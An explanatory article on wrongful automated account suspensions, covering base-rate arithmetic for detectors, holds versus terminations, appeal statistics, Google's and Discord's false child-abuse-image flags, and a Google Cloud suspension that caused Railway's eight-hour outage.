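# Wrongful automated suspensions and false abuse reports, and what they imply for halting AI agents

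## How automated suspensions work and why they hit innocent accounts

In an automated suspension, software freezes or closes an account without a person deciding the case. Social networks, email providers, web hosts and domain registries rely on these suspensions because they have far more customers than their staff could review. The target may be a user account, an internet domain, or a credential such as the secret key one program uses to log in to another. It may belong to a person or a company, and its user may be an AI agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks through tools, accounts and other services.

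A false positive is a harmless account, file, domain or agent that a system treats as abusive. Some false positives come from bad engineering or malice, but many come from good detectors working as designed. When abuse is rare, a detector that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless accounts can still flag ten harmless accounts for every abuser it finds.

### From signal to appeal

A suspension has five steps: signal, decision, action, notice and appeal. Meta's rules for Instagram show how the steps fit together. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, gives the fullest description of those rules in its 2026 decision *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*.

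Suppose someone posts a harmless family photograph and Meta's software classifies it as forbidden. That classification is the signal that can trigger a suspension. The signal could also be an abuse report, which is a complaint from a user, company or program asking a service to act against someone.

The next step is to decide the penalty. For most violations, Meta may add a strike to the account. Strikes expire after a year, and an account that collects enough loses some features and is eventually removed. For a violation that Meta considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, a single instance can be enough for removal, which the Board calls the "one and done" track. If the software puts the family photograph in that category, the owner may lose the account at the first supposed offence.

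The action is whatever the service then switches off. A suspension's reach is everything that stops working as a result, including other services that depend on the suspended account. In the case before the Board, for example, a user with more than 70,000 followers had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and Meta permanently disabled that account and several others linked to the same person. The Board thought the ban was correct.

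The notice tells the owner what happened and why. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires a statement of reasons that covers the facts, the rule, why the content falls under the rule, any use of automation, and the ways to seek redress. But *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 published statements, each from a different platform, and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements with only the author checking its work. Still, owners can hardly contest a suspension if they do not know the reason for it.

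The Board's main criticism of automated appeals is that running the same inputs through the same automated process will produce the same answer. The Board also received more than 750 public comments on its case, many from people who had lost accounts. Some said their appeals were refused within moments, and others said they could not find a way to appeal. The Board called these experiences anecdotal, and people with grievances are more likely to write in, but its main criticism does not depend on these reports.

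### Honest errors and weaponized reports

A wrongful suspension can begin with an honest error, as in Google's suspensions over medical photographs, or with a software fault. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

A wrongful suspension can also begin with a weaponized report, which is an abuse report filed to get an innocent target suspended. The familiar form is mass reporting, in which a group files complaints against one account together. It works best against a service with a report threshold, a number of reports at which the system acts without waiting for a person. A threshold of 50 protects an account from unfounded reports by 49 unconnected people, but one person with 50 accounts can reach it alone.

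A service can measure how often honest errors hit harmless accounts and plan for that rate. Weaponized reports are harder to predict because the attacker chooses whom to report and how often. They can result in a denial of service, an attack that keeps a legitimate user from using a service. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) lists adversarial attacks among the causes of temporary jumps in the number of harmless items removed.

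### Why a good detector flags mostly innocent accounts

Setting attackers aside for now, suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. The base rate, the share of all cases that are abusive before any check, is 0.01%. The service's detector catches 99% of the abusive accounts. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, is 0.1%.

The detector flags 99 of the 100 abusers. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless accounts, or about 1,000. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are truly abusive, is therefore 99 out of about 1,099, or about 9%.

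This is Bayes' theorem at work. With b for the base rate, d for the share of abusive accounts that the detector catches and f for the false positive rate,

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When abusive accounts are very rare (b is tiny), wrongly flagged accounts far outnumber correctly flagged ones unless the false positive rate, f, is tiny too. Raising the detection rate, d, so that the detector caught all 100 abusers would only increase precision from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise precision to about 50%, and another tenfold cut would raise it to about 91%.

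The classic treatment, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied Bayes' theorem to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate. If only one person in 10,000 has a disease, someone who tests positive on a 99% accurate test has about a 1% chance of having it, yet most people would assume they are probably ill. The paper imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

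Axelsson acknowledged that those inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even with considerable changes to them. Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and concluded that the fallacy remained in effect and that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a false alarm rate has to be.

Axelsson worried that a security officer who hears too many false alarms will stop listening. But software that suspends accounts by itself acts on every alarm, so the burden of false alarms falls on the account owners instead of the officer.

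Meta's wrongful removals are a small share of all posts but a much larger share of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put them at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in the quarter, but Meta removed less than 1% of posts in total. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The first rate matters more to someone deciding whether to post, and the second to someone whose post has been removed. These figures cover content and do not give the precision of account suspensions.

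### What a second check adds

One remedy is to check again before acting. Suppose the service runs its 1,099 flagged accounts through a second, equally accurate detector whose errors are independent of the first's. The second detector flags 98 of the 99 abusers and 0.1% of the 1,000 innocent accounts, which is one account. Precision rises from 9% to about 99%.

That result depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Two detectors trained on the same examples will tend to misclassify the same photographs. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will flag 500 innocent accounts, and precision reaches only about 16%. Human review won't necessarily correct these errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that the people who re-examine a platform's decisions share its policy,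 training and tools, and so may make the same mistakes.

The two signals are no longer independent when an attacker can produce both. If the signals are a burst of user reports and a piece of forbidden content in the account, an attacker can file the reports and plant the content, so every innocent account they target fails both checks. With 1,000 such targets, the service ends up with 98 real abusers among about 1,100 suspended accounts, and precision is back at 9%. Adding a third signal that the attacker can also fake would not help. Evidence that the attacker cannot fake would help, but it is hard to find. Someone who steals the password can fake even the account's own activity, and several people who wrote to the Oversight Board said they had lost their accounts because of what strangers did with them.

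### How much evidence a suspension needs

A precision of 9% does not by itself show that the service should do nothing. That depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a given account is abusive, W the harm of a wrongful suspension, and H the harm of leaving an abuser active. Suspending the account does harm only if its owner is innocent, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × W. Leaving it alone does harm only if the owner is an abuser, so the expected harm is p × H. Suspending is the better choice when

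p > W / (W + H)

If a wrongful suspension and a missed abuser are equally harmful, the threshold for suspending an account is a 50% probability of abuse. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version of this rule and shows that it can be right to act against someone who is probably innocent. In its example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely genuine. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance plus the 2% it would have earned, while approving a fraudulent one costs it the whole sum plus the $20 benefit it would have gained from stopping the thief. For a $1,000 payment, W is $40 and H is $1,020, so the bank should refuse once the chance of fraud passes about 4%.

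The bar is that low because a refused payment does little harm. The same reasoning applies differently to holds and terminations. A hold is a reversible restriction that lasts until someone reviews the case, while a termination closes the account permanently. The figures below are invented, and only their ratios matter. They set the harm of leaving an abuser active at 100 units and assume that the review after a hold correctly sorts the innocent from the guilty.

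| Action | W | H | Suspend when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Hold, reviewed within a day | 5 | 100 | about 5% |
| Hold, reviewed after a month | 60 | 100 | about 38% |

The accounts that the single detector flagged have a p of about 9%, which justifies a one-day hold but is far too low to justify termination. Holding all 1,099 accounts prevents 9,900 units of abuse and does 5,000 units of harm to innocent owners. Terminating them all would prevent the same amount of abuse but do 900,000 units of harm. After an independent second check has raised p to 99%, termination is also justified.

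The table includes a month-long hold as a warning. A low bar for evidence is justified only when the hold is short. When the review queue grows, holds last longer, and a service that leaves its bar at 5% is suspending people on too little evidence. Holds are also easy to provoke because they require so little evidence. An attacker who can trigger a new one every morning has effectively shut the account, and W then has to include the whole series of holds.

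Some services lack the milder option. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It can stop an account from broadcasting live, but the next step is a permanent ban. The Board suggested a read-only period as an intermediate penalty. A service can also wait for more evidence before acting, which spares innocent users but lets abusers continue in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of the same base-rate problem, proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them.

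In the formula, p is easy to get wrong because developers often train a detector on a collection in which abusive examples are far more common than in real life. Elkan derives the correction for a change of base rate, and the correction can be very large. If half the training examples were abusive and the detector reports 99% confidence, the true probability on a service where one account in 10,000 is abusive is about 1%. W is also easy to get wrong because the account's owner bears most of it, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for suspension too low.

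### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

The usual appeal statistic is the overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, which does not directly measure how often a service gets it wrong. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the European Union contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and that the platforms reversed around 30% of them. It does not follow that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong, or even that 30% of the contested ones were.

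If the service terminated all 1,099 flagged accounts in the earlier example, perhaps 100 of the 1,000 innocent owners would appeal. The rest would give up or never understand the notice. Suppose 20 abusers also appealed, and the service granted 40 of the innocent owners' appeals and refused all the others. Its overturn rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, even though 91% of its suspensions were wrong. If it granted only ten appeals from innocent owners, the overturn rate would drop to 8%, which would look like an improvement even though 30 more innocent people had lost their accounts.

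Successful appeals give a minimum error rate for removals. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that removes 1,000,000 items and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, regardless of who chose to appeal, provided the platform reversed them to correct errors and not as a goodwill gesture. The true figure could be far higher, because appeals don't reveal how many uncontested removals were wrong.

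A refused appeal does not prove that the suspension was right. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies in the European Union handled more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as evidence that platforms had wrongly upheld decisions. People choose whether to take a dispute that far, so this percentage does not describe suspensions in general.

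The rates at which these bodies side with users also vary widely with how cases are counted, and none of them is an error rate for suspensions. From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where its staff could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The rate rises to about 88% if the count includes more than 7,000 other cases, which the Centre decided for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. Users sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about account suspensions, but it could judge fewer than 150 on their content, and it overturned 35% of those. Another body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

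A service could estimate what share of its suspensions were unjustified by having reviewers judge afresh a random sample of all suspensions, contested or not. A sample of 400 would be enough for a service with 9% precision to estimate that figure to within about three percentage points. Meta already estimates its precision for removed content in this way. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same sample, with a third to break ties, and that the company reports the result as a range.

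An audit can still fail if the reviewers share the system's blind spots, because they will approve its mistakes. Reviewers who see only the file that led to the suspension will also accept any forged evidence in it, just as the software did. To catch malicious reports, an audit needs information from a source other than the people who filed them, and the simplest source is the account owner.

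## Harmless images treated as child abuse material: Google and Discord

In February 2021, Google disabled the accounts of two fathers who had photographed their sons' infections for a doctor. Police investigated both men and cleared them, but neither got his account back. In 2026, the chat service Discord banned more than 8,000 accounts over harmless images. Discord's reviewers cleared those accounts, but a software fault kept the bans in place.

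### Two fathers and their sons' doctors

Kashmir Hill reported the fathers' cases in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022). One of the men, whom she calls Mark, was a stay-at-home father in San Francisco. On a Friday night he noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen, and he photographed it with his Android phone to track the problem. His wife called a nurse, who arranged a video consultation for the next morning and asked for pictures for the doctor to review beforehand. Mark's wife texted some close-ups from his phone to her own and uploaded them to the health care provider's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection soon cleared up.

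Mark's phone also automatically backed up his photographs to Google's servers, where Google's software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Human moderators looked at the pictures and agreed. Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. When Google confirms such a flag, it also searches the rest of the account and, as US law requires, reports what it has found to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for these reports. In Mark's account, the reviewers also flagged a video.

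Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs in the suspension. He also lost his phone number, because his phone plan was with Google. Without the number or the email address, he could not receive the security codes he needed to log in to other companies' services.

At first he expected a quick correction. He had worked as an engineer on a large technology company's tool for taking down videos, and he knew that people often check such software's decisions. He appealed and explained the infection. A few days later Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason.

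By then the San Francisco police were investigating him. Within a week of the photographs, they had a search warrant for everything in his Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" and tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation only in December 2021, from a letter. He asked the investigator to tell Google he was innocent, but the investigator replied that Mark would have to talk to Google himself. Mark appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. In 2022 it told him it was permanently deleting the account. He considered suing but decided it was probably not worth the $7,000 it might cost.

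The other father, Cassio, lived in Houston, and his troubles began about a day after Mark's. He had also taken photographs at a pediatrician's request, and his phone had backed them up to Google. Google disabled his email account while he was buying a house. When he asked his mortgage broker to use a different email address, the broker suspected fraud until Cassio's estate agent vouched for him. A detective cleared him after seeing his messages with the pediatrician, but Google kept his account closed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, pointed out that the timing of the two cases could be a coincidence or could reflect a flaw in Google's software or human review that week.

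Google stood by both decisions. Its head of child safety operations, Claire Lilley, told Hill that the reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in Mark's photographs, and that the video, taken six months earlier, showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer watch the video, but he thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. Hill saw the photographs and found the original flag understandable, since they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. The refusals are much harder to defend, because the police had everything Google had and, in Cassio's case, also the correspondence explaining why the pictures existed.

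### What Google changed

Two months after Hill's article, Google announced that it was working on giving more detailed reasons for suspensions and would let users support an appeal with documents from independent professionals or the police (Jasper, 2022, *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*). Mark had already sent a police report, so the second change would help someone like him only if reviewers gave such documents more weight than they had given his.

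*Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) quotes at length from another article by Hill, published in December 2022. Hill described a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video to Google-owned YouTube in which he danced naked. Google refused the mother's appeal in August. It restored her account after four months, once The Times had raised the case, but did not tell her that it was working again. According to *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, Hill later said that neither of the fathers had recovered his account, though one had retrieved some of the data that Google had given to the police.

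Under its current policy, Google may show the user an educational warning, restrict some services or disable the whole account, depending on how serious the violation is. Users can appeal twice, adding further information the second time, and Google closes any later appeals. Google also promises that a person will review all newly identified abuse material before the company acts on it. The milder penalties could make a mistake far less damaging. Human review is less reassuring, because people had also reviewed the fathers' photographs.

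### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Google and Discord both search for abuse material in two ways. The first is hash matching, in which software computes a short code, called a hash, from each upload and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already confirmed as abuse material. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, finds only exact copies, because changing even one pixel produces a different code. A perceptual hash also finds altered copies.

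The best-known perceptual hash is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* explains how it works. The software converts a picture to greyscale, divides it into small blocks, computes a number for each block and joins the numbers into a code. To compare two pictures, it measures the distance between their codes. Each company chooses how small that distance must be to count as a match. A higher limit catches more cropped or edited copies, but also more unrelated pictures with similar codes.

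PhotoDNA only checks whether a picture is nearly the same as one in the database, and does not interpret what the picture shows. A photograph that someone took the night before would have no copy there to match. An accidental match is possible but should be extremely rare. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) cites an estimate of at most one false match in 50 billion.

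Classification can flag a picture that nobody has seen before. Developers train a model on abusive and harmless images until it can sort new ones by their visual patterns. Google introduced its classifier in 2018 and included harmless pictures in the training so that the software would not flag children in the bath or running through a sprinkler. This technology flagged the fathers' photographs. A medical close-up can look very much like an abusive one, and the image does not show what distinguishes them, such as who asked for the picture and why.

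Published accuracy figures for classifiers are easy to misread. The Commission's report repeats a claim by the child-safety organisation Thorn that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless images that are flagged. Even if the classifier caught nearly all abusive images, both figures could be true only if about one in eleven of the images it checked was abusive. Microsoft found abuse material in about one of every 370,000 items it processed in 2024. A classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of those 9.6 billion items. Companies therefore need people to check what a classifier flags.

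### The case for scanning and acting quickly

Companies could avoid nearly all cases like Mark's by using only hash matching, but they would then miss children whose abuse nobody has discovered yet. A new image may show a child who is still in danger, which is why the National Center's analysts concentrate on material they have not seen before. In 2021 the center alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims. That figure included Mark's and Cassio's sons, so it should be treated with some caution.

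In one example from Google's *What is CSAM?*, Google reported images from a school classroom, some of them previously unidentified, and the police found and protected two children. In another, a single known image led the police to someone who was abusing children in their care, and three children were rescued. Google chose these examples, but the second is a good reason to take even one match to a known image seriously. Known images also matter because their circulation affects survivors. Snapchat's owner, Snap, cites a National Center finding that 67% of survivors say the circulation of their images affects them differently from the original abuse because it never ends.

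People who blackmail children for sexual images create new material every hour, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, and no database can contain it in advance. The European Commission concluded that voluntary scanning appears to contribute significantly to protecting children, although its evidence is patchy. Several countries, including Germany, which accounted for most of the identified children, could not separate the children found through companies' reports from those found in other ways.

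EFF opposes all scanning of this kind and argues for end-to-end encryption, which prevents a service from reading its users' messages. According to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026), the European Union's legal basis for voluntary scanning of messages lapsed on 3 April 2026. The EU has since restored it until April 2028, with an exception for end-to-end encrypted conversations.

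Because speed matters, a company is justified in blocking a suspicious file, alerting the authorities and suspending the account while someone investigates. Once the police have examined the account's contents and found no crime, the company has time to decide carefully, so urgency no longer justifies keeping the account closed.

Techdirt's *Horrifying* plausibly explains why Google refused anyway. If a company restores an account and its owner turns out to be an abuser, the public outcry could be ruinous, whereas an innocent father who loses his email can do the company little harm.

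### What outsiders can check

Google has suspended hundreds of thousands of accounts over child abuse material. Jasper reported that Google made more than one million reports to the National Center and suspended about 270,000 accounts in the first half of 2022. For the second half of that year, Pumphrey Law Firm's *How Does Google Report CSAM?* reproduces Google's figures of 1,130,042 reports and 365,428 disabled accounts. A later edition of Google's transparency report lists 599,046 reports and 360,375 accounts "enforced", a broader category that includes accounts with restricted access. The newest figure, from *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026), is 53,000 reports in 30 days, but Brooks doesn't give the number of suspended accounts.

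These totals do not show how many suspensions were wrong. Jasper described Google's false positive rate as "incredibly low" and said the company uses confirmed abuse material to find identical or similar images. About 90% of the imagery Google reports matches known material, but the explanation does not cover the other 10%, which would include a medical photograph. Even if only one in a thousand of the suspensions in the first half of 2022 was mistaken, 270 people wrongly lost their accounts.

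The European Commission's report contains the most useful outside evidence, because European law requires companies to disclose error figures for message scanning. In 2023, Google's reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that its software had flagged in the European Union, or 1.14%. In 2024 they rejected 10 of 1,834, or 0.54%. These error rates are low, but they cover only hash matching, and they count a flag as correct whenever reviewers confirm it. Google's reviewers confirmed the flags on Mark's photographs, so this method would have counted those flags as correct.

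Google received 297 appeals against such suspensions in the European Union in 2023 and restored 10 accounts. In 2024 it received 216 and restored 19. The Commission declined to draw conclusions from the companies' appeal figures because the companies had not explained why they restored accounts.

Other companies' figures suggest that error rates vary enormously:

| Company | What was checked | Share of flags that reviewers rejected |
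|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Matches with known images in EU messages | 0.54% |
| Yubo, 2024 | Suspected new abuse material and grooming | 13% |
| LinkedIn, late 2021 | Accounts with files matching known images | 59% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Web images collected for AI training | 99.60% |

The result for Yubo, a social app, fits the expectation that classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching. EFF reported that reviewers had confirmed abuse material in only 31 of 75 LinkedIn cases. The sample is small, but LinkedIn was using PhotoDNA, whose estimated error rate is one in 50 billion. The software may have matched the images correctly to a database that contained some legal pictures. The estimate covers only errors in matching, not errors in the database.

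Amazon sent the National Center 1,098,047 reports about images and videos from the public web before people had checked them. After review, Amazon retracted all but 4,376. Nobody lost an account over those images, and Amazon says it has since improved its system. But the company had been scanning for known material, so hash matching can also produce reports that are almost all false alarms.

Amazon was at least unusually open about it. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that only about half of the firms it studied published meaningful and reasonably accurate data on their reports. A random audit of Google's suspensions would test Google's claim, provided the audit included suspensions that began with a classifier.

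### When the image is illegal but the owner is innocent

Even a perfect image detector would not prevent every wrongful suspension. Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, uploaded an AI training dataset to his Google Drive. Academic papers had cited the dataset, and an academic file-sharing site distributed it. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Russo did not know that it also contained child sexual abuse material. Google suspended his accounts, locking him out for months. His report to a child safety organisation eventually led to the dataset's removal.

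The software had correctly identified an illegal file, but the person who uploaded it was not an abuser, so the account was a false positive. A company that measures accuracy by checking only files would count Russo's case as a success.

The Colorado mother lost her account through a similar inference, since her son had made and uploaded the video himself. The NZ Herald describes the similar case of Jennifer Watkins, whose seven-year-old son filmed his bottom on a classmate's dare, using a tablet logged in to her Google account. YouTube told her it was shutting down her channel.

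Such innocent or foolish explanations may be common. EFF cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported to the authorities. It found that 75% had shared the images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage or as a bad joke. Those people were still spreading abuse material, so Facebook had good reason to remove it. But the finding weakens the case for automatically assuming that anyone who shares an illegal image is a danger to children.

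A service can remove a file immediately and take longer to decide whether to suspend the user. In Russo's case, Google could have blocked and reported the dataset but let him keep using his email while someone asked where the dataset had come from. This would also give users some protection against attackers who plant illegal files in their accounts.

### Discord's bans over harmless images

Discord seemed to have a good safeguard against this kind of mistake. Its *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) described using PhotoDNA for known images and, for new ones, a machine learning model that measures how similar two images are in what they depict. Because the stakes were high, staff would review anything that was not an exact PhotoDNA match.

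In the summer of 2026, users complained that Discord had banned them for posting images of chessboards, game textures and inventory screens from the building game Minecraft, which show items in a grid. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) includes a complaint from one user whom Discord permanently suspended for supposed child abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot.

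In early July, Discord acknowledged that it had wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts since May and another 200 over a single weekend. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, as saying that grid-like images led to the 200 weekend bans and "other benign images" led to the earlier ones. Some news reports instead blamed grids for all of the bans.

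The first of three failures was in the matching. Discord said its software looks for similarities to known harmful material, which can produce false positives, but it did not explain why grids in particular resembled that material. Simple repeating patterns may have too little detail for the software to tell them apart, or someone may have added a harmless grid to the database by mistake. Either fault could cause the software to wrongly flag many unrelated users at once.

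A bug then caused the software to ban the account. Discord had meant the software only to pause the user's uploads until a member of staff had reviewed the image. That would have been a mild hold, because the user could presumably have kept reading and writing messages.

Finally, the bans stayed in place even after staff had looked at the images and cleared the accounts. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) quotes Discord's admission that the same bug "prevented the ban from being lifted automatically".

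The matching error alone would have been a nuisance, preventing about 8,400 people from uploading pictures until the review ended. If the reversal had worked, the bans would have ended when staff cleared the accounts. A more accurate detector would have wrongly flagged fewer people, but those people would still have remained banned after staff cleared them.

Human review also failed differently at the two companies. Google's reviewers made a judgement that the police later contradicted, and the company would not reconsider it. Discord's reviewers were right, but their decisions had no effect on the accounts. Better training or more context might have helped Google's reviewers, but Discord's users needed software that carried out the reviewers' decisions.

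Windows Central called 8,000 a very small number compared with Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, but that comparison does not show what share of Discord's flags were correct.

Discord apologised, promised better safeguards and said that it had restored every affected account. Users of X disputed that every account was back in a community note, a correction that users can attach to a post. Discord also conceded that it should have caught the problem sooner. A daily count of the accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned would probably have been enough to do so. That count should have been close to zero, but from May onwards it would have climbed into the thousands.

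## One suspension that stops many services: Google, Railway and Claude

Discord's faulty bans locked people out of their chat accounts. A suspension can do much more damage when other services depend on the account. In May 2026, Google Cloud, which rents out computers and storage, suspended the account of Railway, a hosting company. Google restored access within about 20 minutes, but Railway's outage lasted about eight hours and spread to software running on other companies' machines.

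The harm of a wrongful suspension depends on how many services it stops and how long they take to recover. The company that suspends the account may know little about either, because customers decide what to connect to it.

### A developer's Google account

On 28 November 2026, the programmer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account on X, and millions of people saw it. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), Dunnagan said that Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, would not let him use its models until he completed an identity check, and that Google disabled his account while he was trying to complete it. According to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026), Google claimed at the time that a bot had created the account or used it alongside several others, but Dunnagan had opened it himself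 a few years earlier.

He lost little, because this was a secondary account and Google restored it within a day, but other developers were alarmed about their main accounts. A Google account holds people's email, photos and files, and many people also need it to log in to other companies' services or reset their passwords there. Many developers now feared that a Google ban would cut them off from all of this, whereas someone banned from an Anthropic or OpenAI coding tool loses only that tool. Some suggested opening a throwaway account before trying a new Google model.

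Google soon said the suspension was a mistake and had nothing to do with AI. Its automated systems check for signs that someone has hijacked or abused an account, and in rare cases they produce false positives. Dunnagan accepted this explanation. According to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026), he said the account had been inactive for some time and that activating a gift trial appeared to have set off the fraud detection.

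An idle account that suddenly claims a free offer may well have been taken over by a thief or a bot, so Google has good reason to look for that pattern. But the pattern also fits a person who opens a spare account, leaves it idle and later uses it to try a new AI product. The throwaway accounts that developers were recommending would limit the damage from a suspension, but they might also make one more likely.

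Google promised that people who break its rules for Antigravity or Gemini, its AI model, would normally get a warning first and would then lose only that service. By 1 December it had put part of this promise into Antigravity's terms. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the old and new terms. Under the old terms, rule-breakers could lose their "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts", and some developers had worried that they could lose more than that. Under the new terms, users can appeal, and a suspension "will have no impact on your broader Google account".

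The promise is worth having, but it would not have helped Dunnagan, because Google's security systems disabled his account and the new terms do not limit those systems.

Google's other change would have been more useful to him. On 1 December, it began letting many more people unlock their accounts with a code sent by text. This suits suspected hijackings, where Google needs to know who is using the account, because the real owner can often prove it in seconds. Google can justify such a short hold on fairly weak evidence.

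InternetUA's *Google розширює відновлення акаунтів через SMS* (2026) reports that recovering a Google account by text message will not work in every case and that users should make sure they have linked a verified phone number. Mark, the San Francisco father, lost his phone number along with his Google account, so he could not have received the code. A code also shows only who has the phone, so it can't settle an accusation that the owner has broken the rules.

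Dunnagan also had help from inside Google. When another developer wrote that he was terrified of using his Gemini subscription, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind publicly promised that Google would fix the problem. Sharma points out that most people in Dunnagan's position have only the appeal form. The Colorado mother recovered her account only after a newspaper took up her case. Publicity can correct a mistake quickly, but it favours people with a large audience and a story that is easy to tell. Few people would want to post about being suspended over child abuse material, even if they were innocent.

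For everyone else, a slow recovery can make a temporary loss permanent. An account that stays disabled for a year may become eligible for deletion, according to TechSpot. Google said it was not deleting any of Dunnagan's data, but in anecdotal reports on X, other users complained that files and emails had vanished by the time they regained their accounts.

### A payments freeze that reached YouTube

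The same weekend, another developer, Ed Andersen, wrote that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken at a Family Mart with his Android phone. He said the freeze cut off AdSense, through which Google pays people for showing advertisements. That in turn suspended his channel from the YouTube Partner Program, which lets video makers earn money.

As the story spread, Elon Musk treated it as a case of someone who couldn't buy food because Google had suspended his account, but Andersen had not said he lost his whole account. The sequence of events comes from Andersen's own posts. Kilpatrick replied that he had contacted Andersen directly.

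Andersen argued that Google should block individual services when something goes wrong and leave the rest of the account alone. This may not be enough. By his account, his own freeze began with a single service and spread because AdSense depended on the payments account and the YouTube programme depended on AdSense. Google can hardly send money to a frozen account, but it could let the income build up and keep the channel in the programme until someone has reviewed the freeze.

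The new Antigravity terms have the same weakness. They protect a user's email and photographs, but a company that built its product on Antigravity would still lose that product if Google suspended its access to the tool.

### How a short suspension stopped Railway for eight hours

Dunnagan is an engineer at Railway, according to InternetUA, and Railway had already been through something similar on a much larger scale. Developers give Railway their code, and it supplies the servers, databases and network connections to run it. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Railway has more than three million users, with around 10 million services, APIs and databases. Railway rented some of its machines from Google Cloud for about $2 million a month, according to the technology news site The Stack.

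On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's production account, which ran its live service. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, Railway's own account of the outage, give a detailed timeline. These are the main events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Engineers discover that Google Cloud has suspended the account |
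| 22:22 | Railway files a top-priority support request |
| 22:29 | Google Cloud restores access, but machines remain stopped and disks inaccessible |
| 22:35 | Software on other providers' machines starts to become unreachable |
| 23:09 | The first disk comes back |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| 01:30 | Machines begin to recover |
| 01:38 | The network carries customers' traffic again |
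| 02:47 | GitHub starts limiting Railway's requests, which blocks some logins |
| 02:55 | Customers can reach Railway's dashboard again |
| 03:59 | Railway begins processing new versions of customers' software |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from recovery to monitoring |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident resolved |

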